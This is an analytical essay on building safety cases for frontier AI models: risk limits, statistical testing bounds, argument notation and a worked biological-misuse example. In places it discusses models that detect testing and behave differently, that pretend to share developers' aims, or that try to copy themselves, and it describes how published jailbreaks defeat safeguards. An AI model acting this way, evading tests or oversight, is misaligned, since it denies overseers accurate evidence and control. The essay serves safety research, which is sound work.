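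Suppose an extra filter on a model would cost £15 million a year, mostly because it would block some honest biologists. The developer estimates that the filter would lower the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 100,000, which would save one life a year on average. If the regulator values a life at £2 million and counts any cost above ten times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the developer has to spend up to £20 million, so it must install the filter. If the filter lowers the chance by only 1 in 10 million, the developer has to spend at most £200,000, so it can leave the filter out.

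Meeting the ALARP test therefore still requires estimating risk. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers need figures for software reliability to show that a system's risks are ALARP, and that a company that only follows a standard can miss chances to reduce risk. Ashmore accepts that such figures are not practical for all software.

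Critics call ALARP vague and say it makes companies too cautious. Its main advantage is that a company that has already met the limit must still reduce risk further where reasonably practicable. This would be useful for AI, where a safeguard that is too expensive this year may be cheap next year.

### Capability thresholds

Most frontier AI developers set capability thresholds rather than using any of these criteria directly. These thresholds are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Abilities are easier to test than risks, but the thresholds are often loosely worded. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that a phrase such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently.

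Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), puts a model in its critical category if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's threat scenarios. This test makes it hard to justify stopping a model. A model that made an attack ten times easier would not meet it if the attackers could have carried out the attack without that model, and no model would meet it once a competitor had released a similar one. The framework uses uplift to define its lower categories, but for those the company weighs the risks against the benefits.

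OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But it didn't specify what probability of such harm OpenAI considered unacceptable.

Without a probability, a capability threshold can correspond to very different levels of risk. Suppose the virus trial had shown that the model raises a group of novices' chance of making a weapon from 1% to 5%. If one group makes a serious attempt every ten years, the model adds one attack every 250 years. If ten groups try every year, the same model with the same test score adds one every two and a half years.

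Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI therefore recommend starting with a risk limit and using it to set the capability threshold. A risk model connects the two by tracing the steps from a capability to a harm and estimating how likely each step is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes modeling cyberattacks with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. An analyst can change one estimate, such as how many companies have fixed a known flaw, and see how much the total risk changes.

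The acceptable risk can be too small to test directly. Suppose a government allows a model to add at most one attack in 10,000 years, and one group attempts an attack every ten years. The model may then raise a group's chance of success by no more than 0.1 percentage points. A trial would need about 160,000 novices with the model and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%. Nobody will run a trial that large, so the developer would have to test something easier to measure, such as whether the model can find the mistake in a failed experiment, and then argue that a model without this ability can't raise the chance of success by more than 0.1 percentage points.

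### Who should set the limit

Explicit risk limits have several advantages over capability thresholds alone. A developer that sets its limit in advance can't decide after seeing the results that the risk was acceptable. Limits stated in the same unit, such as expected deaths, also show whether a developer is spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a larger one. Like any performance requirement, a limit lets the developer choose its safeguards.

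The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and knowledge is divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues discuss asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no assessor controls the total estimate.

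They conclude that, for now, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. This seems right, though the objection is weaker than it looks. A company that sets a capability threshold also accepts some level of risk, and leaving the number out makes its judgement harder to criticise without making it more reliable.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the limits, because the people at risk are mostly not the company's customers or shareholders. Regulators in other industries have set limits by looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, copying another industry's limits, or weighing costs against benefits. Copying is the most common method, but an industry with larger benefits might justify more risk. Maritime regulators tried to account for this by calculating aviation's benefit per death and applying the same ratio to ships.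 They measured benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of what AI might contribute, such as scientific discoveries.

A government that sets the risk limit can consult the public first, as American nuclear regulators did. The developer would still have to propose a measurable target and show that meeting it keeps the risk below the limit.

### What a clean test record shows

Once there is a limit, the developer has to show that its model meets it. Suppose the model fails in a proportion p of its uses, and testers run n independent trials that represent those uses. The chance that they see no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is 5% or less, a clean record lets them rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, because they would have caught so bad a model at least 95 times out of 100. For any confidence level C, they need

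(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C,

which for small p gives approximately

n ≥ −ln(1 − C)/p.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the testers need 3/p trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need 4.6/p.

The best-known use of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation on how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, while allowing for some deaths, would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock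 concluded that test-driving alone can't prove that the cars are safe before they go on sale.

The same calculation works for a language model. If testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no harmful answers, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. That sounds good until the model handles a billion requests a day:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Failures per day at a billion uses |
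|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. But a developer can't tell from 10,000 clean trials whether a model never fails or fails 300,000 times a day. Not every failure is a disaster, since most people who receive a dangerous answer will do nothing with it.

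An AI developer has an advantage over a carmaker because it can automate its trials and run millions of them in parallel. Grading the answers is harder. If an automatic grader detects only 80% of harmful answers, the developer needs a quarter more trials to establish the same bound. If the grader also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, 3 billion trials will produce 300,000 false alarms for people to check.

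A single failure in 10,000 trials raises the bound from 0.03% to about 0.047%. The developer can't restore the old figure just by correcting that answer. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, a correction can introduce new faults, and the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the new version for a long time without failures.

### Repeated attacks and chosen attacks

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Testers might reach 10,000 trials by writing 100 kinds of attack and rephrasing each one 100 times. If a model that resists one wording of an attack nearly always resists the others, the rephrasings add almost no evidence. The testers have effectively run 100 trials, so the bound is 3/100, or 3%, instead of 3/10,000, or 0.03%.

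The rephrasings usually add some information. When survey statisticians interview several people from the same household, they account for the similarity between answers by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here, m is the number of trials per kind of attack and ρ is how strongly their results correlate, from 0 to 1. With ρ at only 0.1, the 10,000 trials count as about 920 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.33%. A developer that reports the number of trials should therefore also report how many different attacks they represent.

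Failures also cluster in conventional software, because a system stays in a difficult situation for a while or an error corrupts its memory. Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that assuming test results are independent can make reliability claims too optimistic, though not always. They also found that a perfect record sometimes justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A long perfect run may be one lucky streak in a system that also has long bad streaks, while a few isolated failures are evidence that the system recovers.

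Attackers cause a more serious problem. The 0.03% bound is an average over the kinds of requests the testers sampled, but an attacker will search for requests that get a harmful answer. Even someone who sends requests at random has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 10,000 independent tries if the failure rate is 0.03%. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and needs fewer attempts. Once a method works, the attacker can publish it, and the failure rate for everyone who uses it may then be close to 100%.

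More random trials don't fix this. For a claim about attackers, the developer should state how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. For example, it could report that ten experts with full access for 200 hours found no way to get a complete set of instructions.

Ordinary use can also differ from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the same software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and say they know of no way to convert results from one setting to the other. A model may also behave differently in use because it can detect when it is being tested, as Volkswagen's diesels did.

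### When the limit is too strict to test

Computer scientists recognized the limits of this kind of testing long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Such a computer would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

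They also considered fixing the bugs one at a time and extrapolating the improvement. They tried this with data from six small programs, assuming that each would keep improving at the same rate. Finding the last bug that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. As software improves, the remaining faults show up less often, so each one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a military command system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

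Littlewood and Strigini also asked what to expect from a system that has never failed. If it has run for time t without a failure, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for a further time s is

t/(t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a year without a catastrophe justifies only even odds of a second year without one. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without failure to justify even odds of another billion.

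Testing is more promising for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, they can cover the whole requirement in 16 days. Emergency shutdown systems for reactors are a little like this, and so are some AI safeguards, such as a procedure for cutting off a model that tries to copy itself. Such an attempt might happen once a year in real use, but a developer can stage thousands of them. The staged attempts have to resemble real ones, though, and nobody has seen many real ones.

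No such shortcut exists for catastrophe as a whole. A developer would need 30 million years without a catastrophe to show by observation alone that a model meets Buhl and colleagues' example limit of 1 in 10 million per year. A developer that claims to meet such a limit must be relying mostly on its argument about why catastrophes are unlikely, with tests supporting individual steps of that argument.

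### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. But an engineer may be able to say only "I'm 90% sure this system meets its target". Turning that into a complete prior requires inventing details, and when the test produces few failures, those details can determine the result.

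*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a more careful method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to driverless cars. Let p be the death rate the company wants to rule out, ε a much lower rate that its engineers aim for, and θ its confidence before road tests that they have achieved it. The least favourable possibility is that the rate is exactly ε with probability θ, and otherwise only just above p. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is safe enough are approximately

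θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n).

For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε a hundred times lower. A company that is 90% confident before its cars drive starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure, while one that is 10% confident needs 476 million.

Good earlier evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but some testing is still needed, and no number of miles without a failure will support a claim stricter than ε. The advantage also disappears when failures occur. If the cars had caused 43 deaths, the confident company would need about 79 billion miles to show that they were 20% safer than people, compared with 5 billion in the RAND calculation.

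Updates also reduce the benefit. Suppose the first version of the car has driven its 69 million miles, and engineers are 99% sure the second version is no less safe. The second version must still drive another 19 million miles. If they are only 80% sure, it must drive 170 million, more than the first version did. AI developers, who release new models every few months, would face this problem often.

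Even a long record of safe models is limited evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered a method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. With no other knowledge, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight models without a catastrophe, the ninth would therefore have a 10% chance of causing one, far above one in a million. This estimate applies only if the ninth model is like the first eight.

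The confident company that Zhao and colleagues describe could base its confidence on a simple backup system that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because the test planes didn't crash. An AI developer can have this kind of confidence in ordinary software around a model, such as code that blocks the model's access to the internet. It has much less reason to be confident in the model itself, because no established theory predicts a neural network's behavior from its training.

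Records from real use can strengthen a case, but only if they are detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should. It finds that counting errors without distinguishing these two kinds can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A developer should likewise record separately how often its filter blocks a harmless request and how often it lets a harmful one through.

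### Confidence across a chain of claims

A safety case usually depends on several claims that must all be true. If a developer is 95% confident in each of five independent claims, its confidence that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. With ten independent claims, it falls to about 60%. If the five claims are not independent, the figure can be anywhere from 75%, when no two of them could be false together, to 95%, when they are all true or all false together.

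*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) estimates confidence in part of a published template for a cyberattack safety case. The claim is that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within another five and switching off the model within one more. For illustration, the paper assumes 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in these steps. After also allowing for doubts about the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, it puts confidence in the whole at about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts, gives zero.

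To be 95% confident in all seven parts together, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be extremely difficult, and the seven parts are only a fragment of a full safety case.

Under this method, an author who replaces one vague step with three explicit ones will usually lower the total, even though the argument is now easier to check. The method also assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because the same team and budget may lie behind all three. And it treats every claim as essential, but a good safety case can support an important claim in more than one way. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%, though a second argument rarely helps that much in practice. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for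 the same task. The programs failed together more often than independent ones would, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them.

Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the individual figures with a version of the Delphi method that uses language models instead of experts. Each model gives an estimate, reads the others' reasons and revises it. Other people can repeat this procedure, which makes it better than one employee's guess. But several models can agree and still be wrong, especially if they learned from the same texts.

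A safety case needs to show that the risk is low, and the developer also needs to be confident that its argument is sound. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million and is 95% confident in the argument behind that estimate. If the argument is wrong, the risk might be 1 in 1,000. The 5% chance of a wrong argument then adds 1 in 20,000 to the yearly risk, which is 500 times the original estimate. Further tests that lower the original estimate would hardly change the total, so the developer would do better to look for mistakes in the argument.

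Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to justify, but they found the exercise useful, partly because it can help a developer decide which doubts to work on first. In their example, raising confidence in detecting the attack from 60% to 90% would increase total confidence from about 20% to 30%. Removing all doubt about revising the safety case in time would increase it only to about 22%.

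## Building the argument

A developer with a risk limit and test results still has to explain why the results show that its model meets the limit. Engineers in older industries build that explanation in a fairly standard order. They fix the scope of the case, identify the hazards, write the top claim, divide it into smaller claims, attach evidence to the smallest ones, and then look for reasons the case might be wrong. They usually repeat these steps, because an objection found at the end may force them to narrow the scope.

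### Scope, hazards and the top claim

The scope sets out which system the case covers, who can use it, with what tools and for how long. Buhl and colleagues say it should also list the changes that require an updated case, including further training and changes in access, such as opening a model to everyone after a trial with vetted users.

A vague scope makes a case hard to judge. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by covertly working against its developers' intentions. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. The case covered "internal deployment", which could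 mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also left "severe harm" undefined, so the reviewers defined it as 100 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or losses above $1 billion in a single incident.

The reviewers still found this case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model. Filling its gaps changes what the developer has to prove. A model that a few researchers use on isolated computers can do much less damage than the same model with access to the code for Google Search.

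Companies that build products on a frontier model also need to know what the developer's case covers. For example, a robot maker that wants to use a model to write its control software needs an argument about the model as well as one about the robot. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through this example and notes that frontier developers don't currently provide safety cases that customers could build on.

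Engineers often look for hazards by asking how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to AI. The developer first defines "catastrophe" as a set of specific outcomes it must prevent, such as the theft of the model's weights. It then asks how the parts of its system could cause one of those outcomes, alone or together. For example, an agent that reads customers' files and another that sends email may each be harmless, but together they can leak the files.

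The top claim states how safe the system is within the scope. Researchers disagree about how to word it. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists this disagreement among the problems that prevent anyone from writing a full and correct safety case yet. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose "no unacceptable cyber risk" because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than current methods have. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead claims that expected harm stays below a numerical threshold. Under a performance requirement with a published limit, the developer has to state the claim as a number.

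### Dividing the claim

Nobody can test a top claim directly, so the author breaks it down. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two methods, decomposition and substitution.

Decomposition splits a claim into parts. A developer might divide "no unacceptable cyber risk" into one claim for each kind of attack. This works only if the list of attacks is complete and the separate risks, each acceptable alone, don't add up to an unacceptable one.

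In substitution, the developer replaces a claim it can't test with one it can. "The model can't help an amateur find security flaws in a power station" might become "the model fails this set of hacking exercises". This works only if the exercises resemble the real task closely enough.

These conditions, called side-claims, also need evidence. Leaving them out can make a weak argument look complete, because every stated claim has a test result to support it. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case listed missing side-claims among its faults.

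### Drawing the argument

Gaps are easier to spot in a diagram than in prose. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six main elements, which *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) defines. The examples here are for an AI model:

| Element | Usual shape | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | The model adds less than the permitted risk. |
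| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the author divides a goal | Argue over each identified hazard. |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Report of the virus trial |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information needed to interpret a goal or strategy | The permitted risk and the list of hazards |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | Something the author takes as true | Nobody outside the company has the weights. |
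| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a claim or strategy is acceptable | Independent experts reviewed the list of hazards. |

In a Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, solid arrows lead from each goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows lead to context, assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal marks it as unfinished. GSN is common in British defence. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

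The claims-arguments-evidence format, or CAE, has only three basic elements. An argument sits between each claim and whatever supports it, and explains why the support is good enough. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read, and they add defeaters to the diagram. In CAE, "argument" means a single step of reasoning, while in GSN it means the whole structure of claims.

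Neither notation prevents bad reasoning. The template by Goemans and colleagues includes the claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, meaning attacks unlike any seen before. It lists three kinds of evidence for this claim: monitoring for new attacks, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Feakins and colleagues point out that no argument connects this evidence to the claim.

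The missing argument would have to be something like "if a new kind of attack appears, the developer will notice it and withdraw the model before it does unacceptable harm". The evidence could support that, although confidence in this part of the template was only about 20% in the estimate described earlier. The evidence can't support "no risk", because the developer can respond only after an attack has begun. Goemans and colleagues explain in their text what each kind of evidence is for and admit that harm could come faster than the response, but anyone who reads only the diagram will think the developer has shown more than it has.

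### Searching for defeaters

After assembling the evidence, the author looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. A defeater may show that a claim is false, that the evidence is unreliable, or that the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound.

Google DeepMind argued in its safety case that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and concluded that a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause it. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two in which nobody needed stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

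CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both incidents show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, and the developer has to respond to that. Both were accidents, though, so they don't show how often deliberate sabotage would succeed.

A developer can respond to a defeater by gathering more evidence, narrowing the claim or changing the system. If none of these works, it should record the doubt where the people who decide on release will see it. Goemans and colleagues leave several defeaters unanswered in their template, which is acceptable in a template but not in a finished case.

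### Kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sort arguments for AI safety into four types, which they compare to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. An inability argument claims that the model can't cause the harm even without restrictions, just as an infant couldn't steal the diamond. A control argument claims that measures such as filters and monitoring prevent the harm, as jail would stop the robber. When the developer distrusts the model itself, a control argument claims that these measures would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm. A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause harm but reliably behaves well, like an honest person who could steal the diamond but won't. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgement of a credible AI adviser, much as an owner might rely on the head of a security firm who vouches for the diamond's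 safety.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly that order as models improve. They rate inability arguments based on capability tests as practical and potentially strong, but of little use for very capable systems, because a model that could do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. Developers had begun to move away from inability arguments by 2025. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of its high-risk threshold, and report that Anthropic had activated stricter safeguards for its latest release.

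Buhl and colleagues also distinguish three ways to argue that risk is acceptable, adapted from European railway regulation. A developer can estimate the risk directly, compare the system with another, or show that it followed accepted guidelines. As with the aircraft software standard, following guidelines is good evidence only where long experience supports them, and frontier AI developers lack that experience.

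### What templates offer

A template provides the claims, and the developer supplies the details and evidence. The template by Goemans and colleagues makes an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer first describes ways an attack could happen, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, an amateur might use the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure with the skill of a trained apprentice. The developer then chooses safe exercises that require the same skills, such as finding a string of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Finally, the developer tests the model on these exercises and argues that the testers drew out its full ability. One of the template's defeaters is that developers have an incentive to choose exercises the model will fail.

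Developers following the template must test at least the easiest kinds of attack, on the theory that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. That theory is doubtful because models' abilities are uneven. For example, a model could be poor at teaching amateurs and still save an expert months of work.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offer a broader set of templates in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They reviewed 112 studies and found that safety cases often didn't define what counts as acceptable, were inconsistent about how good the evidence had to be, and rarely linked claims to monitoring after release (at most 10% of the studies did). Their templates require the writer to state what counts as acceptable, how good the evidence must be, and how claims are linked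 to monitoring.

They also provide patterns for four situations common in AI: testers discover new hazards after training, nobody knows the right answers, the system keeps changing, or several thresholds apply at once. They apply the second pattern to a government trial in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for contracts. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In a test on 200 invented bids, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of a human and the model were inconsistent 2.8% of the time.

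Completing the template doesn't make this a strong case. On 200 bids, the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a bid. Two reviewers can also agree because they share a bias. The case sets a tolerance of 5% but doesn't specify whether this limits the inconsistency itself or the increase over the old process. If it limits the increase, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% and the new process would still pass. Even when a template prompts an author to state a threshold, someone has to check that the threshold makes sense.

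### A worked example: a novice and a biological weapon

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model through its own service, and one hazard is that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

The case covers one version of the model for one year. Users need verified accounts and can't download or retrain the model. The safeguards are refusal training, filters on requests and answers, account bans, and payments to people who report jailbreaks. The case covers only novices, whom Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer would need a separate case for each of the other groups: trained biologists, governments, and thieves who steal the weights. The top claim is that offering the model to novices in this way adds no more than one biological attack in 10,000 years, the limit from an earlier example.

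The developer would probably first try an inability argument, which is that novices with the model do no better than novices without it. The ambiguous virus trial can't support that, so the developer has to assume that the model can help novices and argue that the safeguards keep them from getting that help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes the same move from inability arguments to safeguard arguments once a model has dangerous capabilities.

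The claims in this table are adapted from the outline by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Answering novices' questions is the only way this release adds to the risk from novices. | A study of possible routes to an attack, checked by independent biosecurity experts | Users may connect the model to other software and have it do work that the experts assumed a person would do. |
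| The test requests represent the help a novice would need. | Requests written by specialists and compared with the points where novices failed in the virus trial | A novice may ask for the same help through questions that look harmless one at a time. |
| The testers are at least as good at getting past the safeguards as novices are. | Records of the testers' skills, hours, resources and pay | A novice needs no skill to copy a jailbreak that an expert has published. |
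| The model and safeguards are no safer in the test than in use. | Version records, and a repeat of the attacks on the public service | Staff may loosen a filter after release because it blocks honest biologists. |
| Getting past the safeguards takes so long that the added risk stays below the limit. | The testers' times, and expert estimates of how long novices persist | Very few novices have made serious attempts, so the experts may be guessing. |
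| The developer will fix any new weakness before the added risk exceeds the limit. | Timed drills and records of past repairs | A jailbreak may spread within hours. |
| The safeguards will stay in place all year. | A binding company policy, outside audits and security tests | The company may drop an expensive safeguard when a rival releases a cheaper model. |

To estimate the added risk, the developer records how long testers take to get useful answers to the harmful requests. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues suggest letting testers keep their accounts when the system would have banned them, and adding the time a real user would need to get a new account. A separate team measures that time. The developer then compares the total with how long novices are likely to persist.

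Suppose one novice a year makes a serious attempt. Nine in ten give up after three months and one in ten continues for a year. With these and the other invented figures below, the calculation is:

| Situation | Success in short attempts | Success in year-long attempts | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Model without safeguards | 0.1% | 2% | 1 in 345 years |
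| Model with safeguards | 0 | 0.15% | 1 in 6,700 years |

In the second row, the yearly chance of an attack without safeguards is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. With safeguards, it is 0.1 × 0.15%, or 0.015%. The chance would be 0.01% even without the model, so the model with safeguards adds 0.005 percentage points, or one attack in 20,000 years, which is half the limit. Without safeguards, the model adds 0.28 points, which is 28 times the limit.

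Dividing novices into two groups is a simplification. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues borrow the term "felicitous falsehoods" for such simplifications, and propose that the developer list each one and show that it is close enough to the truth for the decision. The developer could test this one by repeating the calculation assuming that more novices persist. If two in ten persisted for a year, with or without the model, the model with safeguards would add 0.01 points and only just meet the limit.

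The calculation also shows that the developer's claim about how quickly it can fix a weakness needs the most work. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues use one month as a placeholder. Suppose that once a year someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards, and that risk builds up evenly over time. A month without safeguards would add about 0.023 points, more than twice the limit for the whole year. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to fix the weakness in about six days. It might do better to find jailbreaks before novices do. In the outline, it does this by buying them on the black market once their price falls to what a novice might pay.

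### The York critique

In the worked example, the developer has already trained the model and is looking for an argument that would let it release the model. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York object to this order. They argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from engineering but mostly use it after development, to justify a release on the grounds that tests found no problem. They want developers to start the case during design, as the York engineers who answered Leveson recommended, and keep it up to date until the system is retired.

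Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues do say they "specifically focus on deployment decisions". The criticism is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend sketching the argument during development and using it to choose safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the discussion too brief.

A Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagram, drawn for comparison, covers two hazards: a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, and a model only pretending to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, it includes measures during development, at release and after release.

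AI developers could reply that they have few design choices to argue from. An aircraft engineer can trace the strength of a wing to decisions about its shape and materials, but nobody decides that a language model will be able to find the mistake in a failed experiment. Lee and colleagues write that the capabilities of AI systems are "not engineered line by line but discovered after training". They conclude that safety cases for AI must rely more on testing and must change as testers learn more. On this view, a case written before training would contain little of use, because the developer wouldn't yet know what the model could do.

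Developers make many choices that affect the risk, such as what training data to use, how much more computing power to use than last time, when to pause training for tests, which tools to connect, and whether to publish the weights. This is true even though, as the reply rightly says, nobody can finish the list of hazards before training or show from the design that a model lacks an ability. In the worked example, suppose that removing dangerous biology from the training data had reduced the risk the model adds without safeguards from 0.28 to 0.05 percentage points. The developer would then have about 40 days to fix the jailbreak instead of six. Making this change after training would mean training the model again, which is expensive enough that most companies would look for a better filter instead.

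Feakins and colleagues are therefore right about when to start, but they haven't shown that an earlier case would be more convincing. The evidence in their diagram comes from published research on safety methods, not from tests of a particular model. Removing data is a reasonable precaution, but a model may infer the missing information from the remaining data, so the developer still has to test the model. There is also little evidence that writing the case early leads to better designs. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues report that working through their example changed the system as well as the argument, but the example involved a fictional robot maker and they were testing their own method.

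A first draft of the argument costs little compared with training a frontier model. A developer could write one before training, listing the hazards it expects and the claims it hopes to support, and revise it whenever tests during training reveal a new ability. If it can't think of any evidence that would support a claim, it can still change its plans for the model.

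## Evidence on dangerous capabilities and safeguards

To show that people won't use a model to cause mass harm, a developer usually argues either that the model can't give them enough help or that its safeguards will stop them from getting it. The first argument is simpler because it doesn't depend on how determined the users are. But it works only while testers can find important things the model can't do, and such things are getting hard to find in the strongest models.

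### From a threat to a test result

An inability argument about biology follows the same steps as the cyberattack template described earlier. Suppose the threat is a novice who wants to grow a known virus, and experts say that novices get stuck when an experiment fails and they can't tell why. The developer chooses a proxy task, a safe task that requires the same ability, such as diagnosing failed experiments with harmless viruses. Testers try to get the model's best performance on it, which is called elicitation. If the score stays below a threshold, the developer concludes that the model can't give the novice the troubleshooting help they need.

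Each step can go wrong. For example, the experts may pick the wrong obstacle. If novices give up much earlier because they don't know how to begin, a model that diagnoses failures badly but plans well would score low and still help them.

The proxy may also be harder or easier than the real task. A harder proxy is dangerous, because a model can fail it and still be able to do the real task. An easier one is better for this argument, since a model that fails it will probably fail the real task too, but it can no longer rule anything out once models do well on it. This has happened with many written biology tests. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models are now up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. With such scores, a developer can't claim that its model lacks the knowledge, but they don't show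 that a novice with the model could carry out the experiment.

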